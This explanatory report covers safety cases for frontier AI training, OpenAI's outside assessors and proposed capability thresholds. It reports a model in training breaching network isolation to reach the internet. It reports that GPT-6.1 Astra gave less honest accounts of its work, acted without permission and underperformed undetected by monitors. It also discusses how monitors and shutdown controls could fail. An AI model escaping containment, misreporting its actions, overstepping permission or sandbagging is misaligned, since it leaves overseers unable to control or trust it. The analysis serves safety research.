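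### Safety cases for training

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied safety cases to development, including training. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubted that OpenAI's proposal would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if fully implemented.

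A safety case for training, unlike one for release, concerns a model that does not exist yet. The developer can test the latest checkpoint, but its argument has to cover the most capable model that could emerge before the next check. If the model's ability might double in that time, the containment has to be adequate for the doubled ability. Checking more often makes ability easier to forecast but slows training.

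OpenAI published the guidelines while its own training was halted. On 20 September, a model in training had got past the network isolation and gained limited internet access. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The breach came after OpenAI had rebuilt its defences in August, so it is strong evidence against relying on isolation alone.

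OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that month. The model had been less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. Neither fault requires a malicious user, so a developer that tested only refusals and jailbreaks could have missed both.

In its account of 18 November, OpenAI describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and from there to external release. During training, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and gives the models no live internet access. When employees start using a model, it can reach the wider internet, Slack and the company's code, so OpenAI has to rely more on alignment and needs good enough evidence of it before relaxing the isolation. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has also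 built a control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control works independently of the individual research programs, so a badly written program cannot prevent the shutdown, but it does not shorten the time people take to give the order.

OpenAI tests the isolation by having its strongest models continually try to break out. This is sensible, but a failed attempt proves little if the model was not trying, and Astra has shown that it can underperform without the monitors detecting it. Human experts should attack the same environment, and OpenAI could plant known weaknesses to check that the models report them.

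### Outside assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to examine its models during training and internal use. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Apollo Research will assess four claims, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists:

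- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

This is close to the outline of a safety case for a model's own behaviour, but the claims depend on one another. If monitors could not detect the reasoning behind subversion, a clean record of internal use would be weak evidence that no model had attempted it. Astra is less prone to reveal incriminating reasoning, so the claim about detection is the one to examine first.

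Critics doubt that the assessors will see enough. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but it cannot use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

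OpenAI has since proposed that every company be required to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever its models are about to pass a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). For the first limit, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at carrying out attacks without reaching the score that would require its developer to present new evidence.
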